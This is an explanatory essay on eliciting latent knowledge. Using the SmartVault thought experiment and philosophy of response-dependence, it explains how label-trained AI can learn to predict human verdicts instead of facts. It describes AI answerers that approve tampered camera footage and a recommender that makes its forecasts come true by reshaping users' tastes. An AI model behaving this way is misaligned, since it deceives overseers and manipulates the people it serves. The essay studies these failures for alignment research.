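# Reporting What a Human Would Conclude Instead of What Is the Case

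## The difference between reporting facts and predicting human verdicts

A question-answering AI answers questions, usually about material it is given, such as a document, a video or a proposed plan. Developers train most of these systems on questions paired with correct answers, adjusting a model until its outputs fit the examples. When people supply the correct answers, the examples record what those people concluded. A system that fits them may have learned to report the facts or to predict what people would conclude. Both methods give the same answers where people judge correctly, but they can give different answers where appearances would mislead people or where people cannot tell. This difference matters to AI safety researchers because they expect to depend on AI systems for answers that no person can check.

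### How labels train an answerer

An *answerer* is an AI system, or part of one, that takes a question and returns an answer. A *label* is the answer marked as correct for a question in the training data. The *labeller* is the person who provides the label, or a procedure that stands in for a person.

Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the model answers a training question, a formula called the loss measures how far the answer is from the label, and an optimization procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss. Eventually the model reproduces most of the labels, and its developers hope it will answer new questions in the same way. If *q* is a question, *e* is the evidence in front of the labeller and *w* is the state of the world, then the label is *h*(*q*, *e*), the conclusion the labeller draws from the evidence, while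 the fact is *f*(*q*, *w*). Training moves the model's answers towards *h*(*q*, *e*), and *f*(*q*, *w*) doesn't appear in the procedure. Facts influence training only because the labeller's conclusions agree with them on the questions the designers chose.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes someone asking a language model, a system built to continue text, what happens if you break a mirror. The model answers that you get seven years of bad luck, since texts often continue that way. A developer who wants better answers marks this one wrong, and marks as right the answer that nothing happens and anyone who says otherwise is superstitious. But these labels also fit the rule of giving that reply to every question, including one about sticking a fork in an electrical socket. Labelling the socket question removes this rule but leaves others, such as giving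 whatever answer the users of a question-and-answer website would vote to the top. Further labels remove more rules, but they can't remove the rule "say what the labeller believes", because they come from the labeller's beliefs.

### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) devised a thought experiment in which this rule does serious damage. The SmartVault is a building that guards a diamond. An AI operates its many sensors and actuators because the ways of combining them are too complicated for the owner to work out. The owner watches the room through a camera.

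The core of the AI is a *predictor*, which takes in the camera's observations so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries them out. People judge whether the outcomes in the predicted videos look good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many sequences of actions and picks one whose predicted video would win approval. The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the plan, but it fails for the same reason. Some plans with reassuring videos keep the diamond on its pedestal, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, for instance by letting a thief tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The search selects plans by how their videos look, so it doesn't favor the real diamond over the photograph. Astral Codex Ten points out that this can happen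 without a thief outwitting the AI.

An obvious remedy is to install more cameras, with some pointed at the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it. It may fail once plans become sophisticated enough, and it is also odd to add sensors to protect the diamond from the security system when that system's own computations contain the missing information.

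Christiano and colleagues propose asking for the information instead. A second output, attached to the predictor, would share the computation the predictor uses to work out what is happening, and would answer questions in words, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They call this output the reporter, and it corresponds to the answerer in the story. The owner would not need to understand how the tampering works, because a "no" is reason enough to reject the plan.

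The proposal assumes that the predictor's computation contains the answer. The argument is that the predictor correctly forecasts that the video will show a diamond after the diamond is gone, and it could hardly do so without representing, in some form, the tampering that produces the picture. This argument rests on what good prediction requires, and nobody has observed such a representation in a SmartVault. The argument would fail for a predictor that used a shortcut, such as having learned that the video nearly always ends with a diamond in view. Christiano and colleagues grant that real models may use simple heuristics like this. They stipulate a predictor that does represent the tampering because they think a training method that fails even in that case should not be trusted.

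### Two answerers with different inputs

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, so that they can say precisely what the added part might learn. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which others. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate how probable the values of the rest are. The predictor's variables might include what occupies each position in space. The labeller reasons with a different net, which has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

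A *direct translator* takes the probabilities that the predictor has computed for all the variables in its model of the room, converts them into the labeller's terms, and reads off the answer. The conversion is simple for the diamond, because the translator only has to find the position that holds it and see which of the labeller's options covers that position.

A *human simulator* takes as input only what the labeller would see: the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted rest of the video. It then runs a model of the labeller's reasoning on this input and outputs the conclusion.

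If *z* is the predictor's picture of the room and *v* is the video and actions, the direct translator computes *T*(*q*, *z*), where *T* is a translation, and the human simulator computes *H*(*q*, *v*), where *H* is a copy of the labeller's judgment *h*. Christiano and colleagues contrast what the human should believe with what the human would believe on seeing that video. The human simulator involves no intention to deceive. It has access to *z* because it shares the predictor's computation, but the function it has learned uses only the part of *z* that shows up on camera.

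| What happens in the vault | Human simulator | Direct translator | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the camera shows it | safe | safe | safe |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | stolen | stolen | stolen |
| A thief takes the diamond, and a faked image hides the theft | safe | stolen | stolen |
| The diamond stays, but glare makes the pedestal look empty | stolen | safe | safe |
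| A thief leaves a replica that the predictor, too, takes for the diamond | safe | safe | stolen |

The first two rows contain *checkable questions*, which the labeller can answer reliably when labelling them. Designers naturally draw their training questions from these rows. Both answerers score perfectly on them, so the training gives no direct reason to expect one rather than the other. The owner wanted an answerer for the questions in the third row.

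### Truthful and honest answers

In the last row of the table, the direct translator is wrong because the predictor has mistaken a replica for the diamond. Better translation would not help, since an AI can report only its best estimate. An answer is *truthful* if it matches the facts, and *honest* if it states what the answerer considers most probable, whether or not that is true. In the SmartVault, "the answerer" includes the predictor whose computation it shares. The direct translator's answer about the replica is therefore honest but false. The human simulator's answer about the faked image is neither honest nor truthful, since the predictor had estimated that the diamond was gone.

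An answer can also be true for reasons that give us no confidence in the next one. When the diamond is safe and looks safe, the human simulator's answer of "safe" matches both the fact and the predictor's estimate, but only because the video happened to be genuine. So a single answer is little evidence of which answerer produced it.

Suppose the predictor estimates a 70% chance that the diamond is safe. The honest answer is then "probably safe, 70%". If the predictor's probabilities are accurate, the diamond will be missing in about 30 of every 100 such cases. A better predictor might lower that number, but a better answerer would not. Someone designing the answerer can therefore aim for honesty, but how accurate the honest answers are depends on the predictor.

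The imagined language model with the mirror fails in the opposite way. Astral Codex Ten supposes that the same model would answer that this is just a superstition if someone asked whether a broken mirror really brings seven years of bad luck. Its first answer would then not be due to a lack of information, and more facts about mirrors would not correct it.

### A thousand plans

The choice of answerer can matter a lot even when the human simulator looks accurate. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the search produces 1,000 plans. In 900, the diamond stays safe and the video shows this. In 60, a thief visibly takes it. In the other 40, a thief takes it and a faked image hides the theft.

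The human simulator correctly labels the 900 safe plans and the 60 visible thefts, but it labels the 40 hidden thefts safe. It is right on 960 of the 1,000 plans, or 96%, but misses 40 of the 100 thefts. The 96% makes it look better than it is because thefts are rare. Labeling every plan safe would be right 90% of the time.

If a planner keeps every plan that the human simulator labels safe, it keeps 940 plans, of which 40 are thefts, a little over 4%. With a direct translator and a predictor that makes no mistakes, it would keep only the 900 safe plans. If the predictor missed 5 of the hidden thefts, the direct translator would accurately report the predictor's mistaken conclusion that those 5 plans were safe, and the planner would keep 905 plans, 5 of them thefts, or about half a percent.

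The percentages also don't show that all 40 errors fall in one category and are the dangerous kind, in which a theft is approved. A second person who watches the same 940 videos will approve the same 40 thefts, so another human review adds nothing unless the reviewer has other evidence.

A planner also won't usually choose among the approved plans at random. Ten plans drawn at random from the 940 would contain, on average, fewer than one theft. But if the planner takes the ten with the most reassuring videos, and faked images are steadier and sharper than live ones, all ten may be thefts. Christiano and colleagues warn of this when they say that a human simulator brings back the incentive to tamper with the sensors, the problem that the answerer was added to solve.

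The 96% also depends on the mixture of plans. A stronger search might find more ways to fake the image, so that 740 of 1,000 plans are safe, 60 are visible thefts and 200 are hidden thefts. The same human simulator would then be right on only 80% of them. It would still label 940 plans safe and 60 as thefts, so an owner who looked only at its answers would notice no change.

### Mathematical proofs that few people can check

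Nobody has built a SmartVault, but AI already produces mathematical results faster than people can check them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of results on open problems from an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the collection holds 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain problems.

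Most of the main results have no Lean formalization. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported from the repository that about 42% have one. For the others, someone has to read the proof and reach a verdict. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most to prove correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* recounts that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that the company revised 14 more. A reader may also be unable to reach a verdict. Melissa Lee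 of Monash University wrote, according to Infobae, that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

Machine checking supplies a label that does not depend on whether a referee finds the argument persuasive. However, the computer establishes only that the proof yields the formal statement written in Lean. A person still has to judge whether that statement captures the problem mathematicians had in mind. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the intended problems. They saw little room for a discrepancy in at least one prominent case, a theorem about the Riemann zeta function (which governs how the prime numbers are spaced), because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

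A verdict can change after publication. In February, OpenAI published attempts at the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge, acknowledging in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such work "is hard to establish without expert review". After expert feedback, the company thought at least five attempts were likely correct, but reviewers found an error in its earlier judgment and deemed incorrect one attempt it had been confident in, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. A training label based on OpenAI's earlier verdict on that attempt would have been wrong.

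None of this is evidence that OpenAI's model predicts the verdicts of referees. Mathematicians make sign errors too, and Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. But a developer who rewards a model for proofs that readers accept is using acceptance as the label, whether or not the proofs are correct. For more than half of these results, acceptance by readers was the only test available at the time of release.

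### The designer's decisions

Someone who wants a direct translator, in the vault or in mathematics, has to settle the following matters, roughly in this order.

1. **Which questions have answers that do not depend on human judgment?** Whether the diamond is on the pedestal is such a question; whether visitors would find the vault impressive is not, and there a prediction of human verdicts is what the designer wants.
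2. **What is the intended answer where nobody can check?** The *intended answer* is the one the designers want. They might define it as what a fully informed person would say, or as what a person would conclude after reflection.
3. **Where do the labels come from?** The designer can label only checkable questions, seek labels from people with more information, or wait for later events to settle the matter.
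4. **What should training reward besides agreement with the labels?** Added penalties and requirements of consistency between answers may favour translation over simulation.
5. **Which answerer did the training produce?** The designer can test it on cases where the labeller is wrong and the truth is known, or try to read the model's own estimate from its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

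## Sorting out the questions whose answer is a human judgment

Before choosing labels, a designer has to work out what would make an answer to each question correct. Training sets mix questions about facts with questions about taste, and the labels look the same because both kinds come from a person who read or watched something and ticked a box. Predicting which box a person would tick is the right goal when the question is whether people would laugh at a joke, but not when it is a factual question about a diamond.

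### Four classes of question

Some questions are *checkable now*, such as whether the word "sublet" occurs in a contract that the labeller has on the desk. Others are *settled later*. For example, nobody has a reliable label for "Will it rain in Lisbon on Saturday?" on Thursday, but anyone can supply one by Sunday. Some questions the asker can *never check*, such as whether rain fell on a certain field on a certain morning in 1206. A question is *response-dependent* if the way certain people would judge under certain conditions determines the correct answer. "Is this joke funny?" is a standard example.

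The philosopher Michael Dummett was interested in statements like the one about rain in 1206, which concern a past beyond living memory. Anyone who thinks that it either rained or didn't, whatever evidence survives, has to accept that what makes the statement true is separate from what would let us know it. Crispin Wright's 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism* compares this view to a machine that people build by giving words their meanings, but that afterwards runs by itself. Meaning and the state of the world together determine whether a statement is true or false, and "at neither point does human judgment or response come into the picture".

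The contract and the Lisbon weather fit the same description. These questions differ only in who can find out the answer and when, and a question can move between classes. For example, the owner of the SmartVault can check on the diamond while standing beside it, but not while watching a faked video. But being impossible to check doesn't make a question response-dependent. People confuse the two when they call a hard question "subjective" because experts disagree about it. This confusion is harmful in a training set because the designer will then treat whatever the labellers say as correct.

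In the notation used for the vault, people are part of the world *w*, so for a response-dependent question, *f*(*q*, *w*) is a fact about how certain people would respond. A direct translator asked whether a joke is funny would use the AI's model of the world to give an honest prediction of whether those people would be amused. A human simulator would give the same answer if the labeller were one of those people and judged in the relevant conditions. If the labellers were bored contractors in one country and the joke was for teenagers in another, the human simulator would predict the contractors' reactions instead of the teenagers'.

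### Judgments that fix an answer and judgments that track it

The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts that depend on concepts of our own responses. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, surveys the accounts that followed. Most use some version of the formula "*x* is C if and only if subjects S, in conditions K, would respond R." For "red", S might be people with normal eyesight, K might be daylight, and R might be the impression that the thing is red. The formula has to be a priori, meaning that anyone who understands the word can know the formula is true without experiment.

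A true formula of this shape does not show that the responses make the thing red. People with good eyesight also see square things as square, and nobody thinks this makes the things square. The problem first appears in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others, but disagree about whether the acts are pious because the gods love them, or the gods love them because they are pious. Wright calls this the *Euthyphro contrast*. In his terms, the best opinions about a subject may fix the facts or only track them.

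A designer cannot tell from labels alone whether a question's answer is a human judgment. If a thousand labels all match the correct answers, the labellers may have been good observers, or their verdicts may have been what made the answers correct. The designer has to know which before deciding what the answerer should do on the next question, where the labellers might be wrong.

Wright proposes four conditions for saying that opinion fixes the facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out these conditions in detail.

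1. The formula must be a priori. Squareness fails, because we can measure sides and angles, and only experience shows that our eyes agree with the ruler.
2. The conditions K must have real content. "In whatever conditions people get it right" does not count.
3. K must not take for granted any fact of the kind in question. To judge a shape, a viewer has to walk around the object, and the several views are useful only if the shape stays the same meanwhile. That requirement assumes that the object already has a shape. (Wright considers stationing several viewers around the object at once, but shape would still fail the a priori condition.)
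4. Nothing else may explain the agreement better. People are authoritative about their own pain because they feel it, so their authority does not show that judging oneself to be in pain creates the pain.

On Wright's account, colour meets all four. He also had to revise the formula to handle a chameleon that is red in the dark but turns green when someone switches on the light needed to see it. While it sits in the dark it is red, but observers in good light would call it green. Wright therefore claims only that colour and judgment agree where the good conditions already hold. Designers have the same problem when a test changes the thing being tested. A comedian who is relaxed in a club may be stiff in front of a panel of judges, who then assess the stiff performance.

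Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, distinguishes two explanations of why such a formula could be a priori. One is that redness is the tendency to look red to normal people. Johnston himself raised a difficulty for this. We say that a tomato looks red because it is red, but if redness is the tendency to look red, this seems to mean "it tends to look red because it tends to look red". Peter Menzies and Pettit replied that the explanation still makes sense if it means that the tendency explains why the tomato looks red on this occasion. Yates doubts that this reply is enough, because it is not clear that a tendency can cause its own effects.

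Pettit prefers the other explanation, in which our responses determine which property the word "red" picks out, but the property itself may be purely physical, such as the way a surface reflects light. Speakers start from how things look. When they disagree, they learn to discount the appearances responsible, such as those under a coloured lamp. The word then stands for whatever physical property causes the remaining impressions. If he is right, an AI could answer questions about colour by measuring surfaces, without simulating anyone. But this works only where people's responses converge on some common property, and their responses to jokes may not.

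### Who judges, and under what conditions

If a designer may specify S and K in any way, every question becomes response-dependent. For example, the diamond is in the vault if and only if observers who are able to tell, in conditions that let them tell, would say that it is. This is true but doesn't help, because the designer would have to know where the diamond is to know which observers to believe. A recruiter must be able to follow the specification without knowing any of the answers, as with "adults who speak Polish, shown the whole film, with no deadline".

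It also matters which time's observers count as normal. Suppose surgeons swapped everyone's experiences of red and green overnight. If "normal observers" means whoever is normal at the time, grass would be red tomorrow, although nothing had happened to the grass. Many philosophers think this is the wrong description, though Yates does not mind it for colours. It looks worse for morality. Simon Blackburn objected that if everyone came to think maltreating animals was permissible, this would not make it permissible and would show only that everyone had deteriorated.

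The usual remedy is to add the word "actual" to the formula, so that S means people as they actually are now. Grass then stays green after the surgery, and the altered people see it wrongly. With S fixed this way, nothing anyone does to people later can change the correct answer.

Peter Railton argued that the remedy rules out legitimate change. He imagined a future in which people reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. Ed shares a taxi with Ethan, from whom he was cloned, and a stranger called Bill. Ed would get more out of talking to Bill, but if the sentiments of people today decide what is good, he ought to talk to Ethan. Railton preferred to speak of what is good *for* a population, but Yates observes that cruelty to animals would then be good for any population whose normal members approve of it.

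A designer can make the choice word by word. "Grammatical" should follow the speakers of the time, since the English of 2126 shouldn't be judged by the habits of 2026. "Funny", in a program that picks tonight's jokes, should follow tonight's audience. Most people would want neither rule for "cruel", which is a reason to doubt that it belongs with "funny".

### A test for sorting questions

A designer can avoid having to settle the theory of colour first by asking whether the correct answer would change if everyone in S were deceived or altered.

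| Question | Changes if everyone in S is deceived? | Changes if everyone in S is altered? | What the answerer should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond on the pedestal? | no | no | its own estimate of where the diamond is |
| Is this joke funny to adults in Leeds? | no, if K requires hearing it correctly | yes | their likely amusement |
| Is this sentence grammatical in Scottish English? | no, if K allows time to work it out | yes | speakers' likely acceptance |
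| Did the pitch cross the strike zone? | no | no | its own estimate of the ball's path |
| Does the pitch count as a strike? | yes | yes | the umpire's ruling |
| Did the defendant do it? | no | no | its own estimate of what happened |
| Did the jury convict? | yes | yes | the verdict |

The test can mislead when the designer has defined S as present people. What was funny to people in 2026 is a question about human reactions, but altering everyone next year would not change the answer. The alteration has to apply to the people specified in the definition, at the specified date.

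Humour is the easiest case to classify. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, can make no sense of a situation being definitely comic if humans could not recognise the comedy even in principle, so comedy has no equivalent of the rain of 1206. A laugh can still be mistaken. Wright describes a kind of truth called superassertibility, which a claim has if some state of information justifies it and it stays justified however much more we learn. Someone who judged a joke funny after mishearing the punchline would withdraw that judgment on hearing the joke properly. K should therefore require that the judges hear the real joke and understand its references.

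Offensiveness raises two questions. One is whether members of a forum would take offence, which a moderation team can label by asking them. The other is whether a remark was culpably insensitive, an example that Wright worked through, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A suitable judge would have to examine the speaker's motives and the foreseeable consequences, make no mistakes of fact or logic, and have sound moral principles. But picking out people with sound moral principles requires moral judgment, so there is no independent way to specify who counts as a suitable judge. Wright concluded that moral qualities are like neither colour nor shape. A company that collects labels for "insensitive" has therefore chosen its judges partly on moral grounds, even if it didn't realize it.

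Philosophers dispute some cases that look more like humour, such as aesthetic value. In *Response-Dependence about Aesthetic Value*, Watkins and Shelley (2012) call response-dependence the dominant view. They trace its dominance largely to a few prevalent beliefs, including the belief that no other view accounts for the connection between beauty and human beings. A designer labelling photographs can avoid the dispute by asking whether viewers would enjoy them.

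People's quick reactions can be wrong about the grammar of their own language. Most people reject "The horse raced past the barn fell" at first reading and accept it once they see that it means "The horse that someone raced past the barn fell." An answerer trained on two-second judgments would learn to call the sentence ungrammatical.

A baseball pitch counts as a strike if the umpire actually calls it one and no review overturns the call. This does not fit Johnston's formula, which concerns how people *would* respond. An answerer that reported what an attentive umpire would have said could get the score wrong. Whether the ball crossed the strike zone is a separate question, which we can check with a camera.

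A jury's verdict has the same structure, with more at stake. The verdict determines whether the defendant is convicted, but not whether he committed the crime, which is why people can be wrongly convicted. A lawyer and an investigator might both type "Is he guilty?" but want different information. The lawyer is deciding whether to accept a plea bargain and wants a prediction of the verdict, so a human simulator would serve her well. The investigator is reopening the case and wants to know what happened, so a prediction of the verdict would only repeat the mistake he is looking for.

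When it is hard to imagine everyone deceived, another check is whether the quality has effects that don't depend on anyone's opinion of it. Wright notes that the ice on a frozen pond can explain why someone believes the pond is frozen, why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why a person stepping onto it slips, and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. Only the belief involves anyone's opinion about the ice. A missing diamond likewise changes the weight on the pedestal. The funniness of a joke can explain laughter and even ticket sales, but only through somebody's amusement. Wright uses the comparison to argue against realism about morals. It works equally well for sorting training questions, because if a quality has effects that don't depend on human opinion, all the labellers could be wrong about it.

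### When the judges disagree

Two people can disagree about a joke without either being mistaken. Wright contrasts this with two photographs of the same scene, which can conflict only if something was wrong with one of the cameras or how someone used it. In the 3:16 interview *Truth, Objectivity, Meaning and Realism*, he calls a subject objective when the best methods of assessment allow only one answer to each question. Simple arithmetic is objective in this sense, and taste presumably is not. If raters disagree about the value of 17 × 24, a designer should find out who made the mistake rather than average their answers.

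A split between people is harder to deal with on response-dependent questions, since there may be nothing to correct. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes it as a recurring problem for theories that explain value by our responses. If to be valuable is to produce a certain response in *us*, what should we say when only some of us have that response?

Machine-learning developers have dealt with disagreement among raters in three ways. The oldest is to take the majority's answer as the label and discard the rest. The second is to keep the distribution, so that the model learns what share of raters gave each answer. The third is to choose a panel deliberately and predict its verdict. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this third kind, for tasks such as detecting abusive comments. Its model predicts each rater's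 answer separately. The user specifies a jury, for instance one with a certain number of women or of Black jurors, and the system fills the seats with modelled raters and returns the jury's decision. When practitioners composed their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

A more recent competition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola, Peng and colleagues, 2025), used data where annotators disagreed about sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. The organisers scored systems separately on predicting the spread of answers and on predicting what particular annotators said. Both goals clearly make sense for sarcasm. They are more doubtful for whether one sentence follows from another, because some annotators in the minority may have misread the sentences, and a system that predicts the spread perfectly would reproduce those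 errors.

The share of people who find a joke funny can depend on which panel rates it. Suppose 6 of the 10 people on panel A find a joke funny, and 3 of the 10 on panel B do. Across both panels, 9 of the 20 raters, or 45%, find it funny.

| Raters | Share who say "funny" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 60% | funny |
| Panel B | 30% | not funny |
| Both together | 45% | not funny |

The pooled figure depends on recruiting equal numbers, so it is less neutral than it looks. If a fraction *a* of the raters resembles panel A and the rest resemble panel B, the share who say "funny" is 0.6*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*), which exceeds one half when *a* is more than two thirds. A company would therefore label the joke funny if it recruited 70% of its raters from A's population but not if it recruited 60%, even though opinions within each population were the same.

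With panels this small, the difference could also be luck. If someone divided these 20 people into two groups of ten at random, a gap of three or more votes would appear about 37% of the time. A designer needs larger panels before concluding that A and B have different tastes. If the difference is real, more raters will measure it more precisely but won't show which panel to use.

The label format also changes what the model learns. If each of the 20 votes is a training example and the loss is the usual logarithmic one, the model does best by outputting 45%, the share of raters who laughed. If the developer first reduces the votes to the majority label, the model does best by outputting 0%, and the votes of the nine people who laughed are lost. The 45% is also easy to misread as uncertainty about a fact, like a predictor's 70% chance that the diamond is safe. Opening the vault would turn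 that 70% into 0% or 100%, but the share of raters would still be 45% if the model knew everything about the joke and every rater.

No procedure for combining votes can choose the panel, because the choice depends on what the answer is for. Someone booking a comedian for panel A's town should ask about panel A. The answer should then name the panel, even though this makes it less satisfying, because leaving the panel out would hide that choice. Wright (2006), in *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb*, points out that people normally make a claim tied to a particular standard as a fallback, after their plain claim has run into difficulty. People who call a dish delicious tend to withdraw the claim if enough others dislike it, which would be odd if they had only meant "delicious to me". A user who reads "funny" will likewise take it to mean more than "funny to six of the ten people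 we asked".

### Questions that mix facts with standards

Many practical questions combine a fact with a judgment. "Is this medicine safe enough?" depends on how often the medicine harms people and on how much harm people will accept for its benefits. The test of deceiving or altering everyone in S gives different results for the two parts. If a misleading leaflet persuaded every patient that the medicine was harmless, the medicine would still damage just as many livers. If patients became more cautious, it would damage livers at the same rate, but that rate might no longer be acceptable.

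Suppose, again with invented figures, that the medicine causes serious liver damage in 8 of every 10,000 patients. The leaflet gives the rate as 1 in 10,000, and a panel of patients would accept a rate of up to 5 in 10,000. An answerer that predicts what the panel would say after reading the leaflet will answer "safe enough". That prediction is correct, but the patients would reject the medicine if they knew the true rate.

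The remedy is to ask the questions separately.

1. How often does the medicine cause serious harm, to whom, and at what dose? The answerer should give its own estimate, with its uncertainty. Trials or later records can supply labels.
2. How much does it help? This is also factual once the designer has said what counts as help, such as months of life or days without pain.
3. Would these patients accept that risk for that benefit? Here the answerer should predict the panel, and K should require that the panel knows the answers to the first two questions.

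In the example, the answerer would report 8 in 10,000 and predict a refusal. The designer still has to choose the panel, because people with a fatal illness may accept a risk that healthy volunteers would not, and a regulator may have its own legal standard.

Judgments of SmartVault outcomes need the same division. "Is this a good outcome?" combines what happened to the diamond with whether the owner would be pleased, and only the second part calls for a human judgment. Labelling the two together rewards the answerer for predicting people's reactions to both.

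This separation keeps human judgment out of the factual part. Some designers instead define even the factual answer as what people would conclude with more information or time, and that proposal needs separate arguments.

### Making an answer correct by changing the judges

When human responses determine the correct answer, an AI can make its answer correct by changing those responses. In the vault example, faking the video deceived the owner but left the AI's answer false. Here the answer can be both honest and true, so checking it for honesty or truth will find nothing wrong.

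Suppose a service recommends comedy to 1,000 subscribers, 450 of whom enjoy a certain style. Its AI wrongly predicts that most subscribers will find the style funny. After the AI has shown them little else for six months, 600 of them enjoy it, and the same prediction is right. The prediction would also become right, without anyone's taste changing, if 250 of the 550 who dislike the style cancelled their subscriptions, because the 450 who like it would then make up 60% of the remaining 750.

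An AI that learns only from stored labels has no such route, because its outputs cannot reach the people who gave the labels. The risk arises when an AI's outputs affect people before they judge and training rewards the AI for their later agreement. A reviewer can check a training setup for both conditions without knowing anything about the model's internals.

Fixing S to the subscribers as they were on 1 January removes the reward in principle, because the correct answer stays at 45% whatever happens afterwards. But by June, the company can no longer survey the subscribers as they were in January. It needs judgments it collected in January, or a comparison group that the AI has not influenced. If enjoyment in such a group rose from 45% to 50% over the same months, then roughly 10 of the 15 points gained among the remaining subscribers would be due to the AI, provided the groups were alike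 to begin with.

Keeping the old judges has the disadvantage Railton described, because people's tastes and standards also change for good reasons. Someone who comes to like an unfamiliar kind of music after hearing a lot of it has not necessarily been harmed. Wright allows that moral sensibilities can improve even if no independent moral facts exist, but says we can recognise the improvement only by using those same sensibilities. A survey can show that the judges changed, and a comparison group can show how much of the change the AI caused. Whether they changed for the better is another question of the culpably-insensitive kind, and there is no neutral panel to answer it.

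## Defining the right answer as what a fully informed person would say

After setting aside questions about people's reactions, a designer still has to say what counts as the right answer to a factual question that nobody can check. A common proposal keeps the human judge and improves what the judge knows:

*The intended answer to question q is what person H would say if H had information I.*

In the SmartVault, a person who knew about the photograph taped over the lens would say that the diamond was gone. Under the proposal, this person's answer is the right one, instead of the labeller's. The proposal is attractive because the designer only has to describe a better-informed person, and doesn't have to say how to translate the AI's model of the room into words. But the description has to specify *I*, which is difficult.

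### Origins in moral philosophy

Philosophers first worked out definitions of this kind for questions about value. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-ethical fact, can picture all of them vividly, has no personal stake or passions, is consistent, and is otherwise an ordinary person. Richard Brandt applied a similar idea to desires. As Loeb (1995) explains, Brandt counts a desire as rational only if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", roughly as much criticism by facts and logic as possible.

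Firth's definition isn't empty, because he left ethical facts out of what the observer knows. The observer knows all the other facts, and its reaction to them determines the answer. But the location of a diamond is a non-ethical fact, so the observer would already know it and a reaction would add nothing.

### What the person should know

Suppose *I* contains every fact, including that the diamond is in a van heading north. *H* then correctly says that the diamond isn't on the pedestal, but only by repeating what the designer already had to find out to write *I*. Deleting the line about the diamond doesn't help much, since *H* can still read a list of everything in the van. If the designer deletes every fact from which *H* could work out the answer, *H* can't answer.

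A shorter list of "the relevant facts" looks more practical, but true facts can mislead. Suppose *H* learns the following, all of it true:

1. The scale under the pedestal shows the same weight as yesterday. *H* concludes that the diamond is safe.
2. Last week a man bought a glass copy of exactly that weight. *H* now suspects a theft.
3. The police arrested him before he reached the building. *H* returns to "safe".
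4. His partner had a second copy and a key. *H* suspects a theft again.

Someone who compiles the list and stops after the third fact gets the wrong verdict from an *H* who has reasoned well. To know that the fourth fact belongs on the list, the compiler has to know how the story ended. (The order in which *H* learns the facts may also matter, which is a problem for definitions based on reflection too.)

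A designer could specify a definite answer without having anyone choose the facts by requiring a stable verdict, one that no further true fact would overturn. This is close to the superassertibility that Wright described for comedy. But nobody can confirm that a verdict is stable without going through the remaining facts, which include where the diamond is. If the designer limits the facts to surviving evidence, the verdict on whether it rained on a certain field in 1206 may settle at "impossible to tell", although it either rained or didn't.

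The designer could instead give *H* more observations, such as footage from more cameras. This choice isn't circular, because nobody has to know the answer to install a camera. However, it defines the right answer as the output of a human simulator with more cameras. If *H* can walk into the vault and test the stone, the observations may be good enough, but then the question was checkable all along. The planner needs answers about plans it hasn't carried out, and for those plans the extra footage is also only a prediction.

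The last option is for an AI to explain the situation to *H*. An honest AI would mention the photograph on the lens. But the designer wanted the definition to specify what an honest answer is, so assuming an honest AI makes it circular. If training rewards explanations that satisfy *H*, a convincing false explanation gets as much reward as a true one. An AI whose honesty had been established some other way would avoid this circularity, and schemes that use AI to help real labellers try to start from something like that.

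### A person who reasons perfectly from the same video

Christiano wrote the option based on observations as a formula before he and his colleagues published their report on the SmartVault:

HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = ω))

- ω is what the person observes, such as a video.
- *s* is a trajectory, a complete account of which objects exist and how they move over time.
- *O*(*s*) is what the person would observe if *s* happened.
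- *P* gives the probability that the person assigns to each trajectory before watching. It combines assumptions about how things start out (cars are probably on roads) with assumptions about how they behave (objects mostly obey Newton's laws).
- *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = ω) gives the probabilities after watching. The person discards every trajectory that would have produced a different video and scales up the rest so that they add up to one.
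- Answer turns these probabilities into words. Asked whether a cat is in the room, it might give "there was until recently, but it probably left just now".

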